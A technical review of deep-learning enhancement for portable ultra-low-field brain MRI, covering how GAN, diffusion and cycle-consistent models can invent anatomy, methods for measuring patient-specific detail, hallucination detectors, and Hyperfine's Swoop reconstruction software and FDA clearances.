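| Model | SSIM, whole image | SSIM, masked | PSNR, masked (dB) | Score, original formula | Score, final formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.839 | 0.705 | 29.6 | 3.63 | 0.764 |
| T-REX | 0.816 | 0.684 | 29.6 | 3.62 | 0.749 |
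| Both combined | 0.832 | 0.711 | 30.4 | 3.72 | 0.772 |
| Zimmermann | 0.823 | 0.715 | 30.0 | 3.68 | 0.772 |

The Sydney entry is clearly ahead under the original formula and level with Zimmermann's under the final one. Its scores may be slightly too high, since the group chose its averaging weights using the same validation scans. The group expected the segmentation to make the images more reliable for diagnosis, but the paper gives no scores for the pipeline without segmentation.

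Averaging the two networks' outputs raised PSNR by about 0.8 decibels, cutting squared error by about 17%. If their errors had been unrelated and equal in size, equal-weight averaging would have halved the squared error. The smaller reduction implies a correlation of roughly 0.65 between their errors, so a detail that appears in both outputs isn't necessarily real.

Grover and colleagues also looked for invented detail around the nose, where the Swoop's coil picks up little signal. In one person's portable scan, the nose region was a dark void. Both networks added features there, and features also appeared there in the combined image. Although a nose belongs in that region, the detail was invented because the scan gave no evidence of what this person's nose looked like.

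The researchers blame the scoring, because the 3 T reference includes the nose and mouth, and a model that leaves them dark scores lower than one that fills them in with a blurry guess. In several cases, a model that produced a sharper and more plausible image of the brain had a lower PSNR than a blurrier model that filled in tissue outside the brain. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

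They recommend scoring only the brain and adding practical tests, such as segmentation accuracy. *ULF-Synth* (2026) uses segmentation to test its enhancement of real portable scans, measuring how well software then segments the hippocampus and basal ganglia. Scoring only the brain, as the final ULF-EnC formula did, avoids rewarding models for inventing features outside it, such as the nose, but still rewards them for guessing at faint cortical folds.

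### Regression and adversarial training

The simplest enhancement networks use paired regression. Given a portable scan x and a 3 T scan y of the same person, training adjusts the network f to minimise the average of |y − f(x)| or of its square. The best possible output is the mean of the 3 T images that fit the portable scan if the error is squared, or their median at each voxel if it is absolute.

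Suppose that 10% of people with identical-looking portable scans have a small lesion with a brightness of 200 at some spot, and the rest have normal tissue with a brightness of 100. A model trained to minimize squared error outputs 110 for everyone, which appears as a faint smudge. A model trained to minimize absolute error outputs 100, so the lesion disappears from the images of people who have it, without any blur to make the uncertainty visible.

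Adversarial training, which GAMBAS also uses, pairs the enhancement network, called the generator G, with a discriminator D that learns to tell its outputs from real 3 T scans. LoHiResGAN, the model that Islam and colleagues built at Monash, has the objective

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x)))] + 100 × |y − G(x)| + (1 − SSIM(y, G(x))),

where E means the average over the training data. (The paper prints the last term as plain SSIM, presumably by mistake, since minimising that would make the images less alike.) The discriminator classifies patches of 70 × 70 pixels as real or generated. A smudge of 110 would look wrong to it because real scans rarely contain one. The generator does better by choosing 100 or 200, and either choice looks equally convincing in the finished image.

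Islam and colleagues tested LoHiResGAN on 50 healthy volunteers. It raised the PSNR of T1-weighted scans from 21.6 to 33.8 decibels, while a U-Net reached 30.7. The adversarial network's lower pixel error is surprising, since regression is designed to minimize that error directly. The U-Net may have needed better tuning. However, Zimmermann also found a small benefit from adding an adversarial term to the training, which raised SSIM from 0.80 to 0.82.

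The Monash group also tried LoHiResGAN on one woman with a fluid-filled cavity left by a brain haemorrhage, and the cavity was clearly visible in the enhanced images. This was an easy test, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because the cavity contains the same fluid as the ventricles of every healthy volunteer. The training data contain nothing similar to a tumour or a fresh stroke. In *AI improves consistency in regional brain volumes measured in ultra-low-field MRI*, which Hyperfine partly funded, the group warns that a model fitted too closely to healthy anatomy could miss disease.

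### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, developers add random noise ε to a clean 3 T scan y, and the network ε_θ learns to predict that noise by minimising

E|ε − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t · y + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, t)|²,

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises and the scan sinks into the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from a noisy one and removes a little noise at a time, with the portable scan as a guide. Different starting noise leads to different images. In the lesion example, a perfectly trained model would show the lesion in about 10% of its outputs and normal tissue in the others. Each image would look sharp and certain, so a clinic that generated only one would have no sign of the doubt.

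In *Bridged Denoising Diffusion in Ultra-Low Field MRI Enhancement Challenge*, Imre, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the diffusion step contributes. They trained their diffusion model on 3 T scans alone and trained a separate "bridge" network on the paired scans to make noisy portable images resemble noisy 3 T ones.

| Version | SSIM | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed portable scan | 0.569 | 17.5 |
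| Diffusion only | 0.601 | 17.6 |
| Bridge only | 0.756 | 22.7 |
| Both | 0.779 | 22.9 |

The researchers note that nearly all of the improvement came from the bridge. The diffusion model added fine texture learned from other people's 3 T scans, but this hardly changed the scores, so the scores are little help in judging whether the texture was correct.

PSNR penalizes even a well-behaved diffusion model. If the true image and the model's output are independent draws from the same set of possible images, their expected squared difference is twice that between the true image and the average of the set. A single sharp output should then score 3 decibels below the blurry average. This may be one reason Zimmermann's diffusion model, which produced several distinct images for each portable scan, wasn't competitive in the challenge. Zimmermann suspects that the model needed more training data.

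### Why low cycle error doesn't rule out invented detail

Cycle-consistent networks can learn without paired scans. One generator, G, turns portable scans into high-field images, and another, F, turns high-field images into portable ones. Each has a discriminator, and training also minimises the cycle error

|F(G(x)) − x| + |G(F(y)) − y|,

so that a scan translated there and back comes out unchanged. Yoo, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Signal Enhancement of Low Magnetic Field Magnetic Resonance Image*, used this approach early on, with 0.06 T and 1.5 T scans of different patients. The discriminators reward plausible texture, as in other adversarial networks, and only the cycle error ties the output to the patient. (The Sydney CycleGAN also had paired scans to learn from.)

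Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Cyclic Self-Supervised Diffusion for Ultra Low-field to High-field MRI Synthesis*, combine the cycle error with a diffusion model and argue that it suppresses invented detail. They split the output into a part A(x) that the portable scan supports and an invented part h(x). They assume that F always turns different high-field images into different portable ones, so that the change in its output is at least some constant m > 0 times the change in its input. If A(x) translates back to exactly x, then

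|F(G(x)) − x| ≥ m × |h(x)|,

and a small cycle error leaves room for only a little invented detail.

The algebra is correct, but m can't be above zero if F imitates a real portable scanner. One Swoop voxel averages the signal from about thirteen 1 mm cubes. Suppose G makes one of these cubes too bright by 10 units and its neighbour too dark by 10. The average stays the same, so an accurate F returns the original portable scan and the cycle error is zero, even though the output contains a false structure. A false vessel or tiny lesion that changes the voxel's average by less than the noise would be almost as hard to detect. The cycle error penalises output that contradicts the scan, such as a large false tumour, but it can't penalise false detail too fine for the scan to resolve.

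F could distinguish such images only by using differences that a real scanner would lose, and networks do learn to do this. Chu and Zhmoginov (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. The first generator encoded information about each photograph in the map as a faint, high-frequency pattern, which the second generator used to restore the photograph. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) reports similar hidden signals in synthetic microscope images, and better segmentation after they were filtered out. A network could in principle erase a visible lesion from the enhanced image, keep a hidden trace of it, and still have a low cycle error.

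Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't show how much the cycle error helps, because no two versions of their model differ only in whether they use it. On scans from London, the full model had a PSNR of 27.02 decibels and an SSIM of 0.762. A version without the cycle constraint, which had only a module for correcting local structure, reached 27.02 and 0.764. The researchers also take higher Dice scores for brain structures as a sign that invented detail is rare, but a false 3 mm lesion would barely affect the Dice score of the white matter around it.

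The comparison of methods is more useful as a test of acquisition shift. The Monash data partly overlapped with the training data, while the London scans were entirely new to the models.

| Method | Training | PSNR, Monash (dB) | PSNR, London (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed portable scan | – | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| CycleGAN | Unpaired | 24.7 | 26.3 |
| Pix2Pix (adversarial) | Paired | 29.2 | 26.6 |
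| SynDiff (diffusion) | Paired | 30.4 | 23.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues' model | Paired | 31.8 | 27.3 |

The best model improved PSNR by 10.7 decibels in Melbourne but only 3.9 in London. Pix2Pix's lead over the unpaired CycleGAN also shrank, from 4.5 decibels to 0.4. Much of what the paired models learned seems specific to the scanners and people in their training data. Some of the drop may also be because the London 3 T reference scans look different, which can lower PSNR even when the anatomy is right.

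### Uncertainty maps

A model can show which parts of its output are guesses instead of trying to prevent them, as Yeow and colleagues' wavelet diffusion model does. A wavelet transform replaces each block of 2 × 2 × 2 voxels with one average and seven differences, which loses no information and lets one graphics processor handle a whole-brain image. The model starts from the portable scan plus noise, rather than from noise alone, and produces a finished image in 16 steps.

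For each patient, the model makes 32 images from different random noise. Their average is the enhanced scan, and their standard deviation at each voxel is the uncertainty map. In the group's example, the individual images are sharp but disagree along the folds of the cortex, where a 5 mm slice records little detail and anatomy varies most between people.

The group tested the average image but not the map. In 19 healthy volunteers, volumes from the average image agreed with 3 T volumes about as well as those from SuperSynth did (median correlation 0.71 versus 0.73). In the 11 patients with cognitive impairment, the group checked only hippocampal and lateral ventricle volumes. Neither test shows whether the image is wrong more often where the map is bright, which would require comparing the map with actual errors voxel by voxel. Yeow and colleagues argue that a 3 T scan isn't a suitable reference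 for this comparison because its contrast may differ from that of the model's training scans. Artificially degrading a high-field scan and using the original as the reference would avoid this problem, but it would test the map only on simulated portable scans.

They warn that high values on the map mark poorly supported anatomy, but low values don't show that the scan resolved it, because the model also produces similar images wherever most brains look alike. This is worrying for a lesion in normally uniform white matter. If the model gives the lesion a 2% chance of appearing in each image, there is about a 52% probability that none of the 32 images will contain it (0.98³²). The map would then show low uncertainty where the enhanced scan is missing the lesion.

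### A network fitted to one person

HULFSynth, by Indrakanti and colleagues, fits a new network to each portable scan instead of training on scans of other people. Fitting takes about 11 minutes. The network is an implicit neural representation, a small network that takes a position (x, y, z) and returns the brightness and tissue type there. Because it stores the image as a continuous function, it can output the image at any resolution.

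The network is trained without a 3 T scan of the patient. A simulated scanner blurs the network's high-field-like image, lowers its resolution, and multiplies the brightness of each tissue by a factor that represents the weaker contrast at 64 mT. The training objective penalises differences between the resulting image and the real portable scan, differences from a tissue segmentation of that scan, and abrupt changes in brightness.

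In 10 people with paired scans, the contrast between grey and white matter was 2.5 times that of simple interpolation, while SSIM fell from 0.81 to 0.77. The researchers also removed the skull from the same portable scans and ran LoHiResGAN and SynthSR on them. Both models added a skull, because their training scans had always included one. This shows that a change in preparation can lead a model to invent anatomy, but it isn't a fair ranking of the methods, because the researchers prepared the scans differently from the way LoHiResGAN is designed for.

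HULFSynth can add false detail, although Indrakanti and colleagues call it "hallucination-free" because it relies only on the observed scan. The network can't copy a structure from another patient, but many detailed images would produce the same portable scan, and the method chooses among them partly by favouring smooth brightness. The extra contrast also depends on the segmentation, which comes from FAST, a program designed for high-field scans. FAST sorts the brain into grey matter, white matter and fluid, with no class for lesions. If it labels a patch of white matter as grey, HULFSynth can draw a sharp border around that patch. When the group substituted labels from each person's 3 T scan, the Dice score of the output segmentation rose from 0.67 to 0.79, so errors of this kind are common even in healthy volunteers.

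Islam, Ekanayake and Chen also use an implicit neural representation in *Ultra-Low-Field MRI Enhancement via INR-Based Style Transfer*, but they transfer structural detail from 7 T scans, which brings back the risk of copying someone else's anatomy into the image.

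## How much of the added detail belongs to the patient

Anatomy copied from someone else is hard to notice because it looks like a normal brain. To test for it, a group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, measured how much fine detail a real portable scan shares with a 3 T scan of the same person (*You Cannot Recover What Was Never Measured*, 2026). They then checked whether the finer detail in enhanced images matched that person any better than it matched someone else.

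### Two brains that give the same scan

An enhancement model can draw on the patient's scan and on its training data. The training data come from other people, so everything specific to this patient has to come from the scan. Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. If X is the patient's brain, Y the scan and Z an image computed from the scan, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another.

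The inequality still allows a model to infer some fine detail correctly from coarser structure. If people with wide ventricles usually have wide folds in the cortex, a model can use a prior learned from high-field scans to estimate the width of the folds from the ventricles on a portable scan. Such estimates may be better than chance, and researchers can test whether they are.

A network can't reliably fill in missing detail when two different brains give the same scan. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) built such pairs from brain images, using a simulated fast MRI scan that skips most of the k-space data. They took a detail such as a cyst from one person's image, removed the part that the fast scan would record, and added the rest to another person's image. The altered image looked realistic and gave nearly the same measurement as the original.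 A neural network reconstructed nearly the same image from both measurements, without the cyst, so it would miss this cyst in a patient who had one. The same thing happened with blood vessels that the researchers added or removed. But a mass left a clear trace in the recorded data, so a network whose output fits the data couldn't invent it.

Iagaru and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every model. Suppose two realistic images, x and x′, both fit the measurement. Whatever image z the model outputs,

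|x − z| + |z − x′| ≥ |x − x′|,

so for at least one of the two possible patients, the output is wrong by at least half the difference between the images. A better network can't avoid this, but a better scan can. Accuracy can even cause the error. A network that always draws the cyst in patients who have it will also draw it in patients without one whose scans look the same.

Noise makes the problem worse because more images then fit the measurement. If a model's output fits the data to within the noise, any false detail in it can change the measurement by at most twice the noise level. Portable scans are noisy, so more false details fall within that limit. In a small experiment, Iagaru and colleagues trained networks to enlarge blurred pictures of handwritten digits. The network trained without noise produced no false details in 100 test pictures, and false details became more common as the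 researchers added noise.

### The finest detail in a portable scan

To find out how fine the patient-specific detail in real portable scans is, the Santa Cruz group used Fourier shell correlation, which compares two three-dimensional images separately at each level of detail. A Fourier transform breaks each image into waves of bright and dark bands. For all waves of similar length, called a shell, the correlation is

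FSC = Re Σ F_X F_Y* / √(Σ|F_X|² × Σ|F_Y|²),

where F_X and F_Y are complex numbers that give the strength and position of each wave in the two images, the star marks the complex conjugate, and Re takes the real part. The result is 1 if the waves match and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Half-pitch is half the wavelength, or the width of one bright or dark band, so a smaller half-pitch means finer detail. The group set the limit where the correlation falls below the "half-bit" threshold, a standard criterion that is about 0.17 for shells containing many waves.

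Each comparison used a portable scan and a 3 T scan of the same healthy person. The researchers shifted and rotated the scans to align them but didn't warp them, because warping could make the scans match where the original images didn't. One set of scans came from the Zenodo repository, and the other from the London volunteers of Váša and colleagues.

| Scans | People | Limit, half-pitch (mm) | 95% confidence interval (mm) |
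|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo, T1-weighted | 8 | 3.16 | 2.46–3.61 |
| Zenodo, T2-weighted | 10 | 3.19 | 1.90–3.67 |
| London, T1-weighted | 11 | 4.81 | 3.91–9.38 |

The Zenodo limits for T1- and T2-weighted scans are almost the same, which suggests they depend more on the scanner and voxel size than on tissue contrast. For the T1-weighted scans, the limit was 3.07 mm within a slice and 5.54 mm across slices. The voxels measured 1.6 × 1.6 × 5 mm, so detail within a slice was only about half as fine as the voxels.

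The London figure is less reliable. When the group tested the method on images with a known limit, it was accurate only up to a half-pitch of about 3.5 mm. The method also gave a limit of 0.58 mm for two of the 11 London volunteers, which is implausibly fine for a 64 mT scan. With a different alignment of the London scans, it gave no usable limit.

Even the Zenodo limit may be slightly too pessimistic, because fine detail in the wrong place counts as missing. As with the LISA labels, aligning whole images can't correct distortion in one part of the head. Simple misalignment had little effect, as moving one scan by 1 mm changed the limit by only 0.24 mm.

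The limit is also an average over the whole brain, and the scan can contain finer detail at sharp, high-contrast borders such as the edges of the ventricles. A lesion too small to resolve, such as one 3 mm across, can still appear as a faint, blurred spot if it is bright enough. A crisp outline around that spot in an enhanced image would come mostly from the model's prior.

### Simulated scans keep too much detail

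Many developers train and test enhancement models on high-field scans degraded to look like portable ones. The Santa Cruz group did the same with the Zenodo 3 T scans, deleting the k-space data that encode detail too fine for the portable scanner's voxels, then adding noise until the signal-to-noise ratio matched that of the real portable scans.

The simulated scans shared detail with the originals down to a half-pitch of about 2.0 mm, 1.16 mm finer than the real portable scans did. Two other common methods, based on blurring or resampling, kept detail 0.94 and 0.92 mm finer than the real portable scans.

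Tissue contrast explains only about a fifth of this difference. When the group matched the brightness of each tissue to the portable scan before degrading the image, the difference fell to 0.91 mm but remained in all eight people. The paper doesn't identify the other causes, which could include distortion, movement, radio interference and noise removal by the scanner's software.

A model trained on such simulated scans learns to use detail between about 2 and 3 mm that real portable scans mostly lack. It can recover this detail from the input in a simulated benchmark but has to fill it in from its prior on a real scan, and the benchmark score doesn't reflect this difference. Olchanyi and colleagues' simulated experiment on Alzheimer's disease may be too optimistic for the same reason. Generators that vary resolution at random, such as SynthSR's, are probably less affected because some of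 their images are coarser than a real portable scan, but the group tested only fixed methods of degradation.

### Comparing an enhanced image with a stranger's scan

A limit on the input doesn't show what a model does beyond it. The model might infer fine detail correctly from coarse structure. To test this, the researchers compared each enhanced image with the person's own 3 T scan and with a stranger's:

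1. Filter all three images so that only detail of about one size remains.
2. Calculate the correlation between the enhanced image and each of the two 3 T scans.
3. Repeat this for 13 sizes, from a half-pitch of 16 mm down to 1 mm.
4. Find the coarsest size at which the person's own scan matches better by no more than 0.05, both there and at the next finer size.

Detail finer than this matches a stranger about as well as the patient. The group checked the method on composite images that combined one person's coarse structure with another person's fine detail. The method placed the switch between the two people at the correct size or slightly finer, so if anything it overstates how much of a model's fine detail belongs to the patient.

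The main test used diffusion models the group had trained on real pairs of portable and 3 T scans, from eight people in the Zenodo set and 21 in the London set. The researchers generated 50 enhanced images for each of four people held out of training. They ran the same test on the unprocessed portable scans and on SynthSR images. The table gives the half-pitch at which each image stopped matching its own person better than the stranger. Smaller is better, and 12 mm, the coarsest possible result, means the image didn't match its own person better at any size the test can report.

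| Person | Passed all checks on the scans | Portable scan (mm) | Diffusion model (mm) | SynthSR (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo A | Yes | 2.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Zenodo B | No | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| London A | Yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| London B | No | 8 | 6 | 8 |

For Zenodo A, the portable scan matched the person's anatomy down to 2.5 mm, but the enhanced images matched it only down to 8 mm. The model lost real structure that the scanner had recorded and put plausible anatomy in its place.

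**Zenodo B.** The enhanced images didn't match this person at any size. But the portable scan matched the stranger's 3 T scan about as well as the person's own, so poor alignment may be the cause.

**London A.** The model preserved the patient-specific structure in the scan, down to 3 mm, and invented the finer detail.

For London B, the enhanced images appear to match better than the scan itself only because they barely passed the threshold at a single size. A model can improve the match at coarse sizes by removing noise, so the result isn't evidence of added information.

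In all four people, the finest detail matched their own 3 T scan no better than the stranger's. SynthSR's results were similar, although its images were less sharp and so contained less invented detail. Its result for London B was originally 5 mm, but only because the image correlated negatively with the stranger's scan and hardly at all with the person's own. Treating negative correlations as zero gives 8 mm, the same as for the portable scan.

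Because the comparison included only four people, and only two passed every check, the group repeated it with people from the training data as strangers. For Zenodo A, the diffusion model's result ranged from 4 to 8 mm and the portable scan's from 2 to 2.5 mm, so the loss of real structure doesn't depend on which stranger the researchers picked. For the other three people, the two ranges overlap.

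Misalignment can't explain the Zenodo results for coarse detail. When the researchers shifted a true 3 T scan by 1 mm, its correlation with the unshifted version stayed at 0.70 or above for half-pitches of 3 to 12 mm, while the Zenodo models' images scored only 0.03 to 0.12. At 1.5 mm and finer, the same shift lowered the correlation to 0.4 or less, so the test is weak evidence about the finest detail, which a model might reproduce correctly but slightly out of place.

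The diffusion models were probably also weaker than the best available ones. Even after a correction for overall brightness, their PSNR was only about 14 to 15 decibels, while leading entries in the ULF-EnC challenge reached about 30. The groups calculated PSNR differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but training on eight people is unlikely to produce a strong model. A network such as GAMBAS, which was trained on 215 pairs of scans, might infer more from coarse structure, and the stranger test could show whether it does.

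The SynthSR result is similarly limited because the group tested the standard single-scan version, not LF-SynthSR, which also needs a T2-weighted portable scan that the participants didn't have. The group also didn't test the newer low-field version or any commercial product.

The researchers examined 24 of the models they had trained, covering five kinds of network. They could run the stranger test on only four, because the portable and 3 T scans for the other 20 didn't correspond well enough. All 24 produced detail finer than the measured limit or, where no limit was available, finer than the portable scan's estimated resolution.

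### Why PSNR and uncertainty maps gave little warning

In the four people, the average enhanced image had a PSNR within 1.4 decibels of the unprocessed portable scan's. A simulated portable scan made from the person's own 3 T scan scored 4.7 to 7.7 decibels higher. PSNR is therefore clearly higher for an image with much more genuine detail, but it hardly differed between images containing invented anatomy and scans containing none. LPIPS, which compares visual features detected by a neural network, was a worse guide, because the enhanced images scored as well as or better than the portable scans in all four people, including Zenodo A.

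PSNR and SSIM also failed to reveal a problem with the test data. The two people the group had set aside from the Zenodo set for testing models on T2-weighted scans were its two most extreme cases. One had badly aligned scans, and the other had an unusually fine limit. Comparing each portable scan with its 3 T partner before testing any model exposed the problem.

The researchers also made uncertainty maps from how much the 50 images varied at each voxel. Uncertainty tended to be higher where errors were larger. For fine detail, a voxel with an error in the top 10% had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen voxel from the rest 77% of the time. But the maps mostly marked regions that are hard to reconstruct in any brain, since they matched errors measured against the stranger's scan (correlation 0.31) almost as well as errors measured against the person's own (0.39).

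In a more direct check, the group scored the images generated for the stranger against each participant's own 3 T scan, so the images were certain to show the wrong person. In the two Zenodo participants, the uncertainty maps located errors about as well in these wrong images (AUC 0.71 and 0.72) as in the right ones (0.71 and 0.69). In London, they did worse in the wrong images (0.59 and 0.41) than in the right ones (0.79 and 0.78). The London maps therefore seem to contain some information about the individual, although the group still concludes that uncertainty maps don't identify invented detail.

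As Yeow and colleagues warn, low uncertainty doesn't show that a detail is real. The 50 images for each Zenodo participant had correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 with one another, even for details of sizes at which they matched the participant no better than they matched a stranger. The London images, by contrast, differed in fine detail, with correlations near 0.15.

### Why volumes can still be right

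*You Cannot Recover What Was Never Measured* exempts volumetry from its criticism because volumes depend mainly on coarse structure. This may seem odd, since small changes in volume move borders very little. If a hippocampus one centimetre high loses 10% of its volume evenly in all directions, its upper and lower surfaces each move by only about 0.17 mm, far less than the 3 mm limit.

The limit is how close two borders can be before they merge, not how precisely a scan can locate one border. A voxel's brightness reflects the mixture of tissues inside it, so moving a border by 0.17 mm slightly changes the brightness of many voxels along it.

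The same reasoning doesn't apply to cortical thickness, because the cortex's two surfaces are about as close together as the scan can resolve. This fits the very weak correlations for thickness in the Boston study.

The exemption also doesn't guarantee accurate volumes from every enhanced image. The diffusion model's images of Zenodo A matched that person only down to a half-pitch of 8 mm, which is close to the height of the hippocampus. A volume measured on such an image could largely reflect the training data, even though the original scan contained better information. The group measured no volumes, so developers still need to compare volumes from each model's images with high-field volumes.

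### Other ways to find invented detail

*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the FDA, defines a hallucination as a plausible error, which can be either impactful or benign. The paper distinguishes these errors from obvious artefacts. A streak across an image may hide a tumour, but a radiologist can see that something went wrong. In the paper's example of a hallucination, an AI-enlarged CT scan shows two loops of bowel where the patient has one, and a radiologist could spot the mistake only by comparing the scan with a reference image. Plausibility depends on the viewer, and a benign error can become impactful if someone later uses the image for another purpose.

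The stranger test measures how much of the added detail is specific to the patient, which is slightly different from how much is correct. Correct detail that is common to most brains matches the patient and the stranger equally well, so it doesn't count as specific. But Granstedt and colleagues wouldn't call it a hallucination, because it is true.

*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from another FDA team, describes a method for finding local errors. It divides the image into small patches and compares each with the same patch in a reference image, using a two-dimensional version of Fourier shell correlation. It flags a patch if the correlation falls too low at too coarse a level of detail. To set the threshold, developers first need examples of invented detail, either from experts or from a theoretical calculation.

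Kc and colleagues tested the method on four brain images of children, using a U-Net trained on adults.

| Image | Patches flagged, of 196 | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reconstruction, all data | 2 | 30.5 |
| Standard reconstruction, a third of the data | 60 | 27.7 |
| U-Net, a third of the data | 43 | 28.2 |

The U-Net images looked clean, but the method flagged about a fifth of their patches. A medical officer who reviewed flagged patches with the team found anomalies in most of them, such as missing folds and thickened grey matter. In a separate CT experiment, one network had a higher PSNR than another but also more flagged patches, although Kc and colleagues note that some of these may be false alarms.

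The method doesn't distinguish invented detail from lost detail. It flagged 37 to 39% of patches in CT images that the team had enlarged by simple interpolation, which blurs an image but adds little false anatomy. Portable scans lack a lot of fine detail, so a developer would have to set the threshold at a coarser level, as Kc and colleagues suggest for low-field MRI. The method also needs a reference image of the same patient.

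In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) approached the problem by deliberately creating false detail. They degraded 1,450 slices from 3 T brain scans to resemble low-field images. From each degraded slice, a diffusion model generated one normal reconstruction and two with false structures in known places, giving 4,350 labelled images. One kind of false structure contradicts the degraded scan, and the other is consistent with it.

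Known labels are useful because people disagree about which details are false. When two experts marked invented regions in 50 images, their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the AUC of several scores for separating images with false detail from images without it.

| Score | False detail contradicts the scan | False detail fits the scan | Real model outputs |
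|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Detector without a reference image | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS did little better than chance, and sometimes worse. SHAFE, the team's own score, compares visual features patch by patch and gives most weight to the worst patches, so averaging doesn't hide a small error. Like PSNR, it needs a reference image. The detector in the last row is a neural network that uses only the degraded scan and the enhanced image, which are all a clinic would have.

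The detector's AUC of 0.77 for false detail that fits the scan is surprising, because comparing an image with the scan can't reveal a false structure that leaves no trace in the measurement. The detector may have learned which structures are rare in normal brains, or it may have detected traces of how HalluGen makes false structures. The lower AUC on real outputs is consistent with either explanation, though people labelled those outputs by hand and their labels may be unreliable.

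Kim and colleagues also report that HalluGen has difficulty creating convincing false detail in uniform regions. This is a serious gap for portable MRI, because a physician would particularly want to know whether a small lesion in otherwise even white matter was real. The simulated scans may also keep more detail than real portable ones, so the detector needs testing on Swoop scans.

Iagaru and colleagues propose a check that requires no high-field scan of the patient or trained detector. A radiologist who doubts a lesion in an enhanced image could replace it with normal tissue and test whether the altered image still fits the recorded data. If it does and still looks realistic, the data are not enough to determine whether the lesion exists. The same check can show whether the model might have missed a lesion.

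However, the check works only if the relationship between the anatomy and the recorded data is linear and known exactly. Researchers outside Hyperfine don't have an exact description of that relationship for the Swoop. Iagaru and colleagues also tried to automate the choice of details to test by looking for pairs of real brains with nearly identical measurements. Among more than 16,500 slices from hospital scans, even the closest pairs differed by more than noise, so for now a person has to choose the details.

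## The deep-learning reconstruction built into the Swoop scanner

Neural networks in the Swoop's software now process most portable scans before anyone sees them. Hyperfine calls this process Advanced Reconstruction and the conventional method, which doesn't use deep learning, Linear Reconstruction. Detail invented by the networks would be harder to notice than in a separately enhanced image, because the scanner's output is normally the first image a clinic receives.

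### Clearances from 2021 to 2026

The Swoop received ten US clearances between November 2021 and August 2026, counting those on Hyperfine's list and the latest one. These changed the reconstruction or the kinds of scan it handles:

| Clearance | Main change |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Deep-learning gridding and denoising for T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR scans |
| December 2022 | Retrained networks and a wider field of view |
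| October 2023 | Denoising extended to DWI |
| May 2025 | Optive AI: deep-learning gridding for DWI, and Advanced Interpolation for all scans |
| December 2025 | DWI in several directions; networks unchanged |
| August 2026 | Isotropic T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR scans; networks unchanged |

Clinics received DWI denoising some time after the FDA (2023) cleared it. According to AuntMinnie's *Hyperfine launches new Swoop MRI system software*, Hyperfine first released it to selected sites in the eighth version of the software. In July 2024, the FDA (2024) cleared faster scans, with no change to the reconstruction steps.

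Hyperfine has called its software Optive AI since May 2025, and Hyperfine (2025) describes it as the tenth generation. It runs on existing scanners without new hardware. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) lists it as a "Special" submission, a shorter route for changes to a company's own device, with a decision after 27 days.

### From k-space to image

The software first removes an estimate of the radio interference. The next step, gridding, turns the k-space data into an image. A fast Fourier transform can do this if the measurements lie on a regular grid, but the Swoop's don't. Linear Reconstruction spreads each measurement over nearby grid points and then applies the transform. This method is linear, so doubling every measurement doubles the brightness of the image.

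Advanced Gridding replaces this calculation with a neural network. In *Hyperfine Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, a company white paper, Sofka, Siddiqui and Siegel describe a chain of six blocks, each of which compares its image with the original k-space data. The paper gives no formula, but in published networks of this type a block typically computes

x_new = x − s × A*(Ax − y) − N(x),

where x is the current image and y the recorded data. A calculates the data that the scanner would have recorded from x, A* converts the mismatch back into an image, and s sets the size of the correction. N is a trained network's estimate of the remaining blur and artefacts. The middle term pulls the image towards the measurements, and the last term pulls it towards what the network learned in training.

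DWI also uses an older method called FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which needs no training images. It looks for an image that fits the data and can be described by a few large coefficients, usually those of a wavelet transform. Each round reduces the mismatch with the data, then moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, called the threshold. With a threshold of 5, a coefficient of 20 becomes 15 and a coefficient of 3 becomes 0. This removes most noise, because it consists of small coefficients, but it also removes any lesion too faint to produce larger ones.

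Advanced Denoising is a second network, which processes the finished image in small patches. Sofka and colleagues report that the 2021 software raised the signal-to-noise ratio by 60% over Linear Reconstruction. Achieving the same gain by averaging repeated scans would take about 2.6 (1.6²) times as long. However, the averaged image would contain more information about the patient, because averaging adds new measurements while the network only processes existing ones.

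The remaining steps rotate the image into a standard orientation, correct geometric distortion and even out the shading from the coil. Advanced Interpolation then presumably fills in values between the measured ones. The FDA's August 2026 summary lists this step without explaining it, though it deserves more explanation than the others because estimating values on a finer grid is close to super-resolution.

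For DWI, the software also maps how freely water moves in each voxel, calculated as ln(S₀/S_b)/b. S₀ and S_b are the voxel's brightness without and with diffusion weighting, and b is the strength of that weighting. Physicians use this map to recognise a fresh stroke. If a network changes either the weighted or the unweighted image, the map changes too.

### Hyperfine's safeguards

According to the August 2026 summary, Hyperfine trains its models only to remove noise and encoding artefacts. The summary doesn't explain how the models are "explicitly prevented from changing image features". The white paper gives three reasons for confidence in the 2021 version: the training data resembled low-field scans, the networks work on small patches, and Advanced Gridding checks its image against the k-space data.

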